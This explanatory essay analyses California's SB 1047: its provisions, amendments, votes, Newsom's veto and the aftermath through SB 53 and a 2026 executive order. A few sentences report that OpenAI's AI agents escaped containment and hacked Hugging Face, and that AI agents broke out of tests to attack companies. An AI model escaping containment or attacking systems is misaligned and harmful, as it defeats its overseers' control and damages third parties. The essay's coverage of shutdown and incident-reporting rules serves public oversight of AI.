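# What the fight over California's SB 1047 cost and built for AI safety politics

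## What it means to spend or build political capital

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It addressed catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener on the same subject, which mainly requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle such risks.

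The people involved in the fight over SB 1047 still disagree about the bill. In September 2026 Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, asked several of them to look back on it. Wiener and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote his state's first AI safety bill, called the veto a mistake. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Newsom's office pointed to SB 53. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had urged the veto, had no regrets.

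That dispute is about what would have happened if Newsom had signed the bill. Judging whether advocates were wise to bring it at all requires a comparison with a 2024 in which Wiener introduced nothing, or something smaller. A person can think that both the veto and the attempt were blunders. People usually argue about the attempt in terms of political capital, and whether AI safety advocates used up what they had or came out with more.

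### How a California bill becomes law

Anyone can propose a bill, but only a legislator can introduce it. Each member may introduce 35 bills in a two-year session, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, so an advocate's proposal has to compete for a place. The legislator who introduces the bill is its author. In Sacramento, "sponsor" usually means an outside organisation that helps draft the bill and campaigns for it, though elsewhere in US politics it means the legislator.

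Policy committees in each house examine a bill's merits, and fiscal committees also examine the cost of about 80% of bills (Micheli, 2024, *CA Legislative Explainer*). An ordinary bill then needs 21 votes in the 40-member Senate and 41 in the 80-member Assembly. The governor can sign it, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. The legislature has 60 days to override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. The California Budget & Policy Center calls overrides "extremely rare", and the last one was in 1979.

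So a bill with large majorities in both houses can fail because of one person, and its supporters can do little afterwards except start again. SB 1047 came in the second year of its session, so starting again meant a new bill and another full round of committees and votes.

### Goodwill, coalition and legislative familiarity

Political capital is the standing, relationships and organised support that let a group get political decisions it could not otherwise get. Common usage is looser. Casey (2008), in *Defining Political Capital*, complained that most people who use the phrase assume its meaning is obvious, and proposed treating it as a compound of money, contacts, skill, moral reputation and other resources. This idea is useful here because the resources that made up SB 1047's support behaved differently from one another, and three of them matter most.

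Goodwill is the willingness of a particular politician, company or expert to listen to a group or do it a favour. A group can't transfer it to anyone else. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and based his account of the fight on anonymous supporters of the bill, gives an example involving one of the bill's opponents. In 2021, the investor Ron Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign against recalling Newsom and helped rally the technology industry behind it. Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024. If Newsom felt he owed Conway a hearing because of that earlier help, Conway had goodwill with him.

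A coalition is a set of organisations that put their own name, staff or money behind the same bill, whatever their reasons. When Newsom signed SB 53, its co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, a progressive non-profit, emphasised CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the law provides for. Members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, although Dean Ball, a policy analyst and critic of the bill whom Alexander quotes, said that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether.

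Legislative familiarity is the knowledge and reusable text that legislators, staff, advocates and opponents gain from working on a bill. A committee staffer who spent the summer of 2024 analyzing SB 1047 knows in 2025 what a compute threshold is (a legal cut-off based on the number of operations used to train a model, 10^26 in both bills), whatever she thinks of Wiener. Nine days after the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024) wrote in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that later bills should build on SB 1047's yearly outside audits. They thought the perjury penalties in the first draft were arguably unnecessary and had helped attract criticism of the bill.

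Public opinion differs from all of these. Alexander reports that when supporters and opponents of SB 1047 agreed on neutral wording for a poll, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. Newsom vetoed it anyway. A governor has little to fear from public opinion until an organisation turns it into letters, donations or votes. Casey suggests that public opinion may be a political market of its own, where exchange is faster and easier than in elections or lawmaking. The public could have liked AI regulation just as much in 2025 as in 2024 while advocates lost all their allies in the Capitol, so steady polling would not be evidence that advocates had kept their political capital.

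### Where the comparison with money fails

Whether political capital shrinks when it is used depends on its form. Favours tend to run out, since a legislator who has cast one difficult vote for a group may not want to hear from it again for a while. Familiarity grows, because people learn about a bill by reading it, and the tenth meeting on a subject goes faster than the first. Coalitions can grow stronger or weaker, as organisations that have campaigned together may find the next campaign easier or may blame each other for a defeat.

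*Money and Power*, a 1971 article by the political scientist David Baldwin, raised a more basic objection. Some of his colleagues had begun to treat power as the currency of politics, but Baldwin argued that political power is better compared with purchasing power, which is a relation between a buyer and a seller, than with money, which is a resource. Both kinds of power vary in scope (what one can get) and domain (from whom one can get it). An American quarter won't work in a French vending machine, but people overlook such limits because almost everyone accepts money for almost everything. Political power is much more limited. SB 1047's supporters had enough influence to win majorities in both houses of the legislature, but that influence did not work on the governor.

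Political capital also has no common unit. Casey thought that polls and campaign donations could measure parts of it, but there is no standard way to weigh a friendship lost in Congress against an ally gained in organised labour. Without one, there is no single answer to whether the fight left advocates with more or less political capital.

Opponents also have political capital. Alexander attributed the defeat to people who had been building political influence for decades, since before the AI safety movement existed. A campaign can therefore strengthen its supporters and still leave them in a worse position, if it prompts their opponents to organise faster.

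### Three hypotheses

The "used up" hypothesis is that the fight left advocates with less goodwill. Anton Leicht makes the fullest case for it in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*. Leicht argues that before 2024, advocates could pitch safety rules as common sense, prudent if the risks were real and harmless if they were not, and politicians of any party could support them without expecting trouble. After the veto, everyone knew that such a bill would lead to a fight, and anyone who wanted to stay out could cite California's example. Leicht adds that none of this proves the strategy was mistaken from the start. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise took the veto as a possible sign that catastrophic risk was becoming less influential in the AI debate.

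If goodwill did run out, the record of 2025 and 2026 should contain legislators who voted for SB 1047 but avoided its successor, SB 53, and offices that stopped taking meetings with Wiener or the sponsors. Drafters should also have dropped the compute threshold, which Leicht expected to be politically damaged because Newsom's veto message had criticised it. Some of the same people plainly said yes a second time, which is evidence against the hypothesis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, records a Senate vote of 37 to 0 and a threshold still at 10^26, and Newsom signed the bill. But a group with less goodwill can also pass a bill if it asks for less, and the same analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The 37 to 0 vote is weaker evidence still, because the Senate voted before Wiener had added the main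 transparency requirements. Cases in which somebody gave up something to help would be stronger evidence.

The "built" hypothesis is that the fight left advocates with a coalition and knowledge that they used later. Alexander made an early version of this case soon after the veto, writing that advocates had learned that most Californians and most legislators were with them, and had earned some respect on the left by standing up to large technology companies. Evidence for the hypothesis would include the same organisations returning alongside new ones, SB 1047's clauses reappearing in later bills, and joint work on matters beyond the coalition's own bill. Encode AI, a youth-founded group that co-sponsored both bills, said that in 2025 it led five open letters, together representing more than 150 organisations, against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Such a moratorium is a form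 of preemption, in which federal action blocks state law on the same matter.

Evidence that sponsors drifted away after 2024 would count against the "built" hypothesis, as would signs that SB 53 owed its passage to something other than the fight over SB 1047. An obvious alternative is the expert working group that Newsom convened after the veto, whose report SB 53 set out to put into law. But the group's recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out in September 2025. Without SB 1047, there also would have been no veto to follow up. It is therefore hard to say whether the working group is a rival explanation for SB 53 or a product of the fight.

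The "hardened opposition" hypothesis concerns counter-mobilisation, in which opponents respond to a political threat by organising for the long term, with money, staff and election spending. Leicht predicted this as well, arguing that because the safety side was organised in 2024 and its opponents were not, SB 1047 was "the easiest that AI safety policy was ever going to get". Money and staff that outlast the bill would be evidence for the hypothesis. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network built around a super PAC. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The network's backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had masterminded the campaign against SB 1047, according to Transformer's *AI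 embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that the super PAC had over $51 million in hand by April 2026.

The super PAC's money might have come even without the fight over SB 1047. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, had emboldened the founders. Bloomberg Government reports that the industry was motivated by a growing patchwork of state rules. Evidence that the super PAC's backers named SB 1047 or targeted its supporters would tie the group to that bill in particular. Some of the resistance to SB 53 was milder, which points against such a link. The committee's analysis lists the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations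 as opposed unless amended, which is a bargaining position.

All three hypotheses can be true at once, of different relationships. Suppose an advocate asks a moderate legislator for a yes vote in 2024. The legislator's donors complain for a month, and she stops taking the advocate's calls. A union that signed the letter of support assigns a staff member to follow AI bills. A venture capital firm that had ignored Sacramento hires a lobbyist there. The advocate has lost goodwill, gained a coalition partner and acquired a better-organised opponent. Transformer's September 2025 report describes a similar mixture: companies objected to SB 53 quietly in Wiener's office, instead of writing op-eds as they had a year earlier; an expert report revived most of the vetoed ideas; and there were two new super PACs.

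### The limits of a single case

Every claim about the effect of SB 1047 rests on a guess about what would have happened without it. Other vetoed bills offer a rough comparison. Lathan (2026), in *This San Diego Lawmaker’s Bill Died, but Its Not a Total Loss*, reported that State Senator Catherine Blakespear still had something to gain from a bill on factories' environmental rules that the governor had vetoed, so a defeat can be useful outside AI too. But the comparison is limited because eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom against SB 1047, an unusual step over a state bill.

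AI itself also kept changing. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by September 2026 its leaders were calling for a stronger SB 53. In between, according to Mission Local, OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its own AI agents had escaped containment and hacked another company. The hack explains the company's change of position better than anything advocates did in 2024. Any legislator who warmed to regulation in those two years may also have been responding to changes in AI rather than to advocates.

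Most of the judgements also come from participants. Wiener was running for Congress when he told Mission Local that events had proved him right. Newsom's office was defending his decision, and Alexander's sources had just lost the fight over the bill. Bill texts, sponsor lists, votes, campaign finance filings and predictions made before the outcome deserve more weight than anyone's recollections.

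After the veto, Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements, and bet that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible. Alexander doubted it, writing that supporters had already watered the bill down and that he saw no hidden group of opponents waiting for a slightly weaker one. In September 2025 Ball, who had by then worked in the White House and left, put the chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month at roughly 75%. It did, with whistleblower protections and transparency rules but without mandatory audits. Ball's bet looks good, but we can't tell from it whether the lost fight was needed first, since a bill as modest as SB 53 might have passed in 2024.

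## What SB 1047 required, and how it passed and was vetoed

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the legislature amended it ten times before it reached Newsom. People arguing about the bill often have different versions in mind. For example, the first draft included perjury penalties that were gone by the end of August. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) is the enrolled text, the final wording that both houses approved and Newsom vetoed.

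### Which models and which harms

The bill applied to "covered models", which were those trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. In 2024 the two thresholds were roughly equivalent. A leading AI chip of the time delivered about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so reaching 10^26 would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour. If the rental price then fell by half, the same training run would cost about $70 million and the bill would no longer apply to it. From 2027 a state agency was to revise the compute threshold every year, but the dollar threshold could only rise with inflation.

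Separate rules covered fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and took on the duties of a developer. Smaller modifications were meant to produce a "derivative", for which the original developer still had some responsibility. But the bill seems to have contained a drafting error. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a cheaper fine-tune was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this, because cheap fine-tuning is an easy way to remove a model's safeguards.

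Most of the duties referred to "critical harm", of which the bill listed four kinds. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, a term the bill did not define. The second was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, conducted by a model or with its precise instructions, that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The third was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence. The fourth covered other harms of comparable severity.

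A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Harm from a chatbot repeating a textbook's description of nerve agents would have been excluded, but it might have counted if the chatbot had supplied steps the textbook left out.

### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, have a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including the risk that somebody would modify the model later, and when the developer would order a shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full one on request.

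Before releasing the model, the developer had to carry out its assessment and keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A company could therefore publish an honest protocol, follow it fully, and still break the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous. The bill required "reasonable care" rather than proof of safety, and a court could consider how good the protocol was, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similarly powerful models.

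The shutdown requirement was narrower than the popular phrase "kill switch" suggests. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that it applied to models that companies directly controlled. If a company had published its model for anyone to download, the bill did not require it to be able to switch off other people's copies.

From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, with the first due within 30 days after a model's release. Developers would not have needed a license or state approval to release a model, but the ban on unreasonably risky releases would have given the state grounds to go to court.

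The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a critical failure of its controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. These events had to be reported only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

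The whistleblower protections were broader than the rest of the bill. An employee could go to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even one too small for the bill's other rules to cover, and even if the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints and send monthly updates to the person who had complained.

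When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, SB 1047 also required the company renting it out to record the customer's identity and means of payment, ask whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines involved.

### The attorney general, the board and CalCompute

The attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that only just met the $100 million test, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A property loss far below $500 million was enough. The attorney general could also seek damages, or ask a court for an injunction before any harm had occurred.

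A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance under the bill. Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill, would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to Senate confirmation.

SB 1047 would only have set up a 14-member consortium to write a framework for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and even that depended on the legislature providing money in a later budget. Supporters sometimes implied that the cluster was closer than this. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as having established CalCompute.

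### What the amendments gave up

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the March 20 version, which already had the bill's main parts: duties for developers and computing providers, a state oversight body and a public computing cluster. The bill went through five sets of amendments in the Senate. The spring drafts covered more models than the final text, because they included any model trained with less computing that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. They also gave oversight to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology.

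Wiener made the first big concessions in June, when the bill was in the Assembly and startup founders, investors and open-source developers were campaigning against it. He dropped the performance test and added the $100 million floor, so that a small company could not fall under the law merely because its model was good. The floor also meant that the law would no longer cover a cheap model as capable as an expensive one. Wiener also limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, which addressed a complaint from people who publish their models openly. Further amendments followed Assembly committee votes on June 18 and July 2.

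In July Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. Its main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted the law to hold companies responsible for catastrophes but let them decide how to prevent those catastrophes. It did not want the state to penalise a company for a safety plan that officials thought inadequate. It also opposed the new division.

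Wiener accepted much of this. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the resulting amendments on August 15, and they went into the text on August 19. Bustamante, summarising the bill for a European legal newsletter, attributes the changes to industry advice and singles out the removal of the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties for unsafe practices unless they had caused harm or created an imminent threat. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, which brought the bill closer to ordinary negligence law. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning was a concession to people who build on open models.

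Anthropic did not get every change it wanted. The state could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred, the audits stayed in, and the Board of Frontier Models took over part of the abolished division's role. On August 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) counted Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters and Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents. The August changes thus won Wiener qualified support from Anthropic but not from the other three companies. The bill's text last changed on August 22.

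### The votes

These counts come from the record of actions in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which copies the legislature's history of the bill.

| Date in 2024 | Vote | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
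| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

Secondary accounts often differ on the vote counts. Some give 49–15 for the Assembly or 29–9 for the Senate, and some treat the 32–1 vote from May as the final one. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives 41–9 for the Assembly. Since the bill needed 41 votes to pass, that count may date from before every member had voted. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), the official record, lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name and notes no changes of vote.

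The California State Assembly's journal also shows that at least 13 members who were voting that afternoon did not vote on SB 1047. Seventy-seven members voted on the housing bill just before it and 77 on the product-safety bill just after it, but only 64 voted on SB 1047. Withholding a vote hurts a bill as much as voting no, and attracts less attention. Seven Democrats voted no, including Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes.

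Opposition grew while the bill got weaker. Senate votes against it rose from one in May to nine in August. The final Senate vote was above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 required there.

### The campaign for a veto

Newsom received the bill on September 9 and had until the end of the month to decide. The lobbying had started well before then. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described an intense effort by the technology industry against a bill that would have become a de facto national standard. The opponents included Andreessen Horowitz, apparently Ron Conway, and the Chamber of Commerce, which asked for a veto.

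Democrats in Congress made a veto politically easier for Newsom. On August 15, eight California members, including Lofgren and Khanna, wrote to him opposing the bill. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, whose San Francisco district overlapped with Wiener's, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". On August 21, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a letter to Wiener that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any specific provision.

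Many opponents objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications rather than the general technology, much as nobody would hold the maker of an electric motor responsible for every machine built with it. He favoured narrower measures, such as rules on deepfake pornography. Critics also thought "reasonable care" was still too vague, since no one knew what a court would expect of a developer trying to prevent an unprecedented disaster. Supporters replied that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law. They had a point, but the bill did increase companies' legal exposure by letting the attorney general bring a new kind of case, with penalties that grew with the cost of the model.

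The open-source objection was harder to answer. Meta publishes the weights of many of its models and cannot monitor or recall them after release. The June amendments removed the duty to shut down copies beyond a developer's control, but a developer still had to consider, before release, what others might do by modifying the model, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. A company can respond to misuse of a closed model by changing the safeguards or cutting off a customer, but it would have had to judge the risk of an open model correctly in advance. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that this would discourage open release and hurt the academics who depend on it. Supporters could say that an irreversible release warrants more caution, but they would then be conceding that the bill weighed more heavily on open models.

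OpenAI and the members of Congress also thought the federal government should regulate frontier AI, because national security is a federal responsibility and companies would struggle if each state wrote its own rules. Federal law would have overridden the bill wherever the two conflicted, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. Wiener argued that Congress showed no sign of acting.

The members of Congress also argued that the bill focused on extreme, hypothetical scenarios, and that the science of testing models for such risks was too immature to support legal duties. They were right about testing, because the bill required developers to consider guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was still writing. No model had caused anything close to a critical harm by 2024, but a law meant to prevent a first catastrophe has to be passed before there is a past one to cite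 as evidence, so the lack of disasters could not show whether the law was needed.

### The veto message, claim by claim

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He expressly rejected two of the main arguments made by allies who wanted the veto: that there was no problem to solve, and that California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

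Newsom's first criticism was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He was right about the bill's limited coverage. The state could lower the compute threshold from 2027, but it could never cover a model that cost less than $100 million to train. But Wiener had added that minimum to reassure smaller companies, and a bill without it would have alarmed many of the people asking for a veto.

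Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The duties did apply however customers used the model, so a company whose chatbot was mostly used to write emails still needed the audit. But the developer had one protocol and one yearly audit for each set of obligations, not a new test for each use. The settings Newsom listed matter most for harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use a general chatbot, with no sensitive data or official decision involved.

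He then argued that regulation had to be adaptable because the technology was "still in its infancy". The bill did provide for annual updates to the compute thresholds, the audit rules and the state's guidance. But it fixed the basic duties and the $100 million figure in statute, so changing those would have taken another bill.

Newsom's last main criticism was that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain what such an analysis would contain or which provision it would change. He pointed to the AI Safety Institute's work and his own administration's studies of threats to infrastructure as better examples, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. He promised to keep working on legislation with the legislature and experts, and announced a group of these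 experts the same day.

Wiener replied that the criticisms conflicted, since Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and called the risks urgent while wanting the state to be cautious. That is a fair description of the message, but the criticisms can be reconciled, because a governor could want lighter duties on a wider range of models. Wiener also called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", given the researchers who had helped to write it, though this reply relies more on their credentials than on evidence. He made a stronger complaint about timing, saying he would have welcomed this input from Newsom's office while there was still time to change the bill.

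### Stated reasons and suspected motives

Newsom's veto message does not mention liability or open source, perhaps the opponents' two strongest arguments. But on September 17, at the Dreamforce technology conference in San Francisco, he had said he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community, and had distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. The message therefore may not include all of his reasons, and some of the missing ones were matters of policy.

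Supporters suspected that influence was the real reason for the veto. In a statement that Wiener's office released with his own, Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said the veto demonstrated the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Others pointed to Conway and to Newsom's presumed interest in running for president. All of this is circumstantial, and even if Newsom listened to Conway because of his help against the 2021 recall, we don't know what Conway said or whether it affected the decision.

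Newsom gave one motive near the top of his veto message, where he wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that he took seriously the responsibility of regulating them. If he believed the bill would drive some of them away, he had a reason to veto it whether or not any of their investors had ever given him money. His objection to the bill's compute threshold looks less decisive in hindsight, since he later signed SB 53, which used the same threshold.

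## Whether the fight used up goodwill

Leicht wrote soon after the veto, before anyone knew what Newsom or the legislature would do next, so we can compare the argument with what happened. Leicht's central premise was that SB 1047 ended the common-sense pitch, which had appealed to pro-business politicians as well as to those who liked regulation. Leicht thought this appeal might explain some of the movement's less likely supporters, among them British and German conservatives and a few Republican senators. The fight then revealed a large alliance of companies, open-source developers and sceptical academics who would oppose such rules. The alliance would have formed even if Newsom had signed the bill, but advocates would at least have gained a law.

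The second premise is that the veto gave reluctant governments an excuse not to regulate AI. An official in a country trying to catch up in AI could argue that if safety rules were too burdensome for California, no other government could manage them. A sceptic could add that California's politicians understand AI unusually well and like regulation, so a safety bill that failed there was probably a bad one. Leicht noticed that supporters had made this worse by calling the bill minimal, because the case for a stronger bill looked weak if even a minimal one couldn't become law in California.

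Leicht also worried about enforcement. Most of the leading developers are in California, so another government that wanted to stop an illegal training run or shut down a dangerous model would probably need the state's help. SB 1047 would have created a Californian board for that government to work with. Newsom's veto prevented that, and it gave officials elsewhere a reason to doubt California would cooperate, which they wouldn't have had if Wiener had never introduced the bill.

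The last premise concerned compute thresholds. Leicht expected opponents of the next bill to quote Newsom's criticism of them.

### How the predictions did

The prediction about compute thresholds held up badly. Leicht thought later bills would probably keep the thresholds for lack of a better method, and both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same 10^26 operations as SB 1047. But the threshold does not seem to have caused much trouble. The industry complaints about SB 53 that Transformer described in September 2025 were about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

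However, the threshold may have survived partly because legislators had made it easier to defend. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million in an earlier version, so the law targets large companies rather than expensive models. According to Transformer, this addressed one of the biggest criticisms of SB 1047.

New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws after Newsom's veto, with stronger requirements than California's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. They did so even though the veto could plausibly have given other governments cover for not regulating AI, since leaders around the world followed Newsom's decision, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. In September 2026 the legislators behind the three states' laws, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech of Illinois,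 jointly called on AI companies to agree to pace their development, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

The effect on governments abroad is harder to know, since a ministry that dropped a plan because of California would have had no reason to announce it. Most frontier developers had signed the European Union's code of practice by September 2025, but the EU had committed to regulating AI before the veto, so it was never one of the undecided governments Leicht had in mind.

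Interest in catastrophic risk may also have been fading already. Bailey (2024), in the American Enterprise Institute commentary *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, cited both the veto and the lack of apocalyptic language at the United Nations General Assembly during the same weeks. The veto can hardly have caused the change of tone there. Bailey, who opposed the bill, also called the debate over it an encouraging sign that policymakers were starting to pay attention to AI.

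California committed to enforcement in 2025 with SB 53, which lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation. Yet at a hearing that August, a state official said the hack had not met SB 53's threshold for reporting, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reported. A foreign official might now doubt California's ability to learn of incidents in time more than its willingness to act.

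### Newsom

Advocates needed Newsom again within a year, so his treatment of them is the clearest test of whether they had lost goodwill. On the day of the veto, he was already offering them other measures. His office announced that he had signed SB 896, which had the state's emergency services office expand its work on the threats generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties (Governor of California, 2024). He told the office to study water systems next, and then communications.

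Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, and his press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), described it as "commonsense guardrails", words that Leicht thought advocates could no longer use. Signing the bill had some political downside. Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, had said that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry", and OpenAI had asked him to exempt companies that signed up to the European code or a federal safety agreement. But the downside was smaller than in 2024 because industry lobbying had already weakened the bill, as Winshell reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025).

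Newsom went much further in 2026. In early September he signed laws that set standards for outside AI auditors but did not require companies to use one. On September 18 he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state agencies until November 16 to advise him on changing the law. He wanted advice on placing auditors inside the largest developers' labs, having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file, and requiring a kill switch that an outside body would keep testing. He also asked about widening the definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state, to include loss of control over a model.

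Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutdown. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) called Newsom's order a "change of tune", but he did not present it as one. The order's preamble credits his 2024 expert group and SB 53 but does not mention SB 1047. It repeats the count of leading AI companies in California from his veto message, but adds that innovation was "fully compatible with common sense regulations".

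Newsom was still promoting the kill switch when he released the recommendations in November, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that, with less than six weeks left in office, he said he was "ready to go" on new laws but wanted legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session.

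None of this looks like a favour to advocates, and Newsom might have done it for political reasons whatever he thought of Wiener. He is a likely presidential candidate, and Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) described him in April as positioning himself as Trump's opposite on AI. AI agents had also alarmed the public by breaking out of tests and attacking other companies. Still, if the fight had used up advocates' goodwill with Newsom, he should have become harder to persuade. Instead, he went further on frontier AI each year.

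### The Democrats who opposed the bill

The eight House members who wrote to Newsom in August 2024 were Lofgren, Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa, according to a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Lofgren was especially active, telling Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit", Roll Call (2024) reported. She and Eshoo also wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly. After the veto, Lofgren praised Newsom and said in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats that rules on AI risk should be based on empirical data and come from the federal government.

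At least one safety group still thought the members of Congress who had sought the veto were worth appealing to. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Pelosi and others, urging them to lead in Congress on the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). The group wanted whistleblower protections, among other things. Two years later, there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI.

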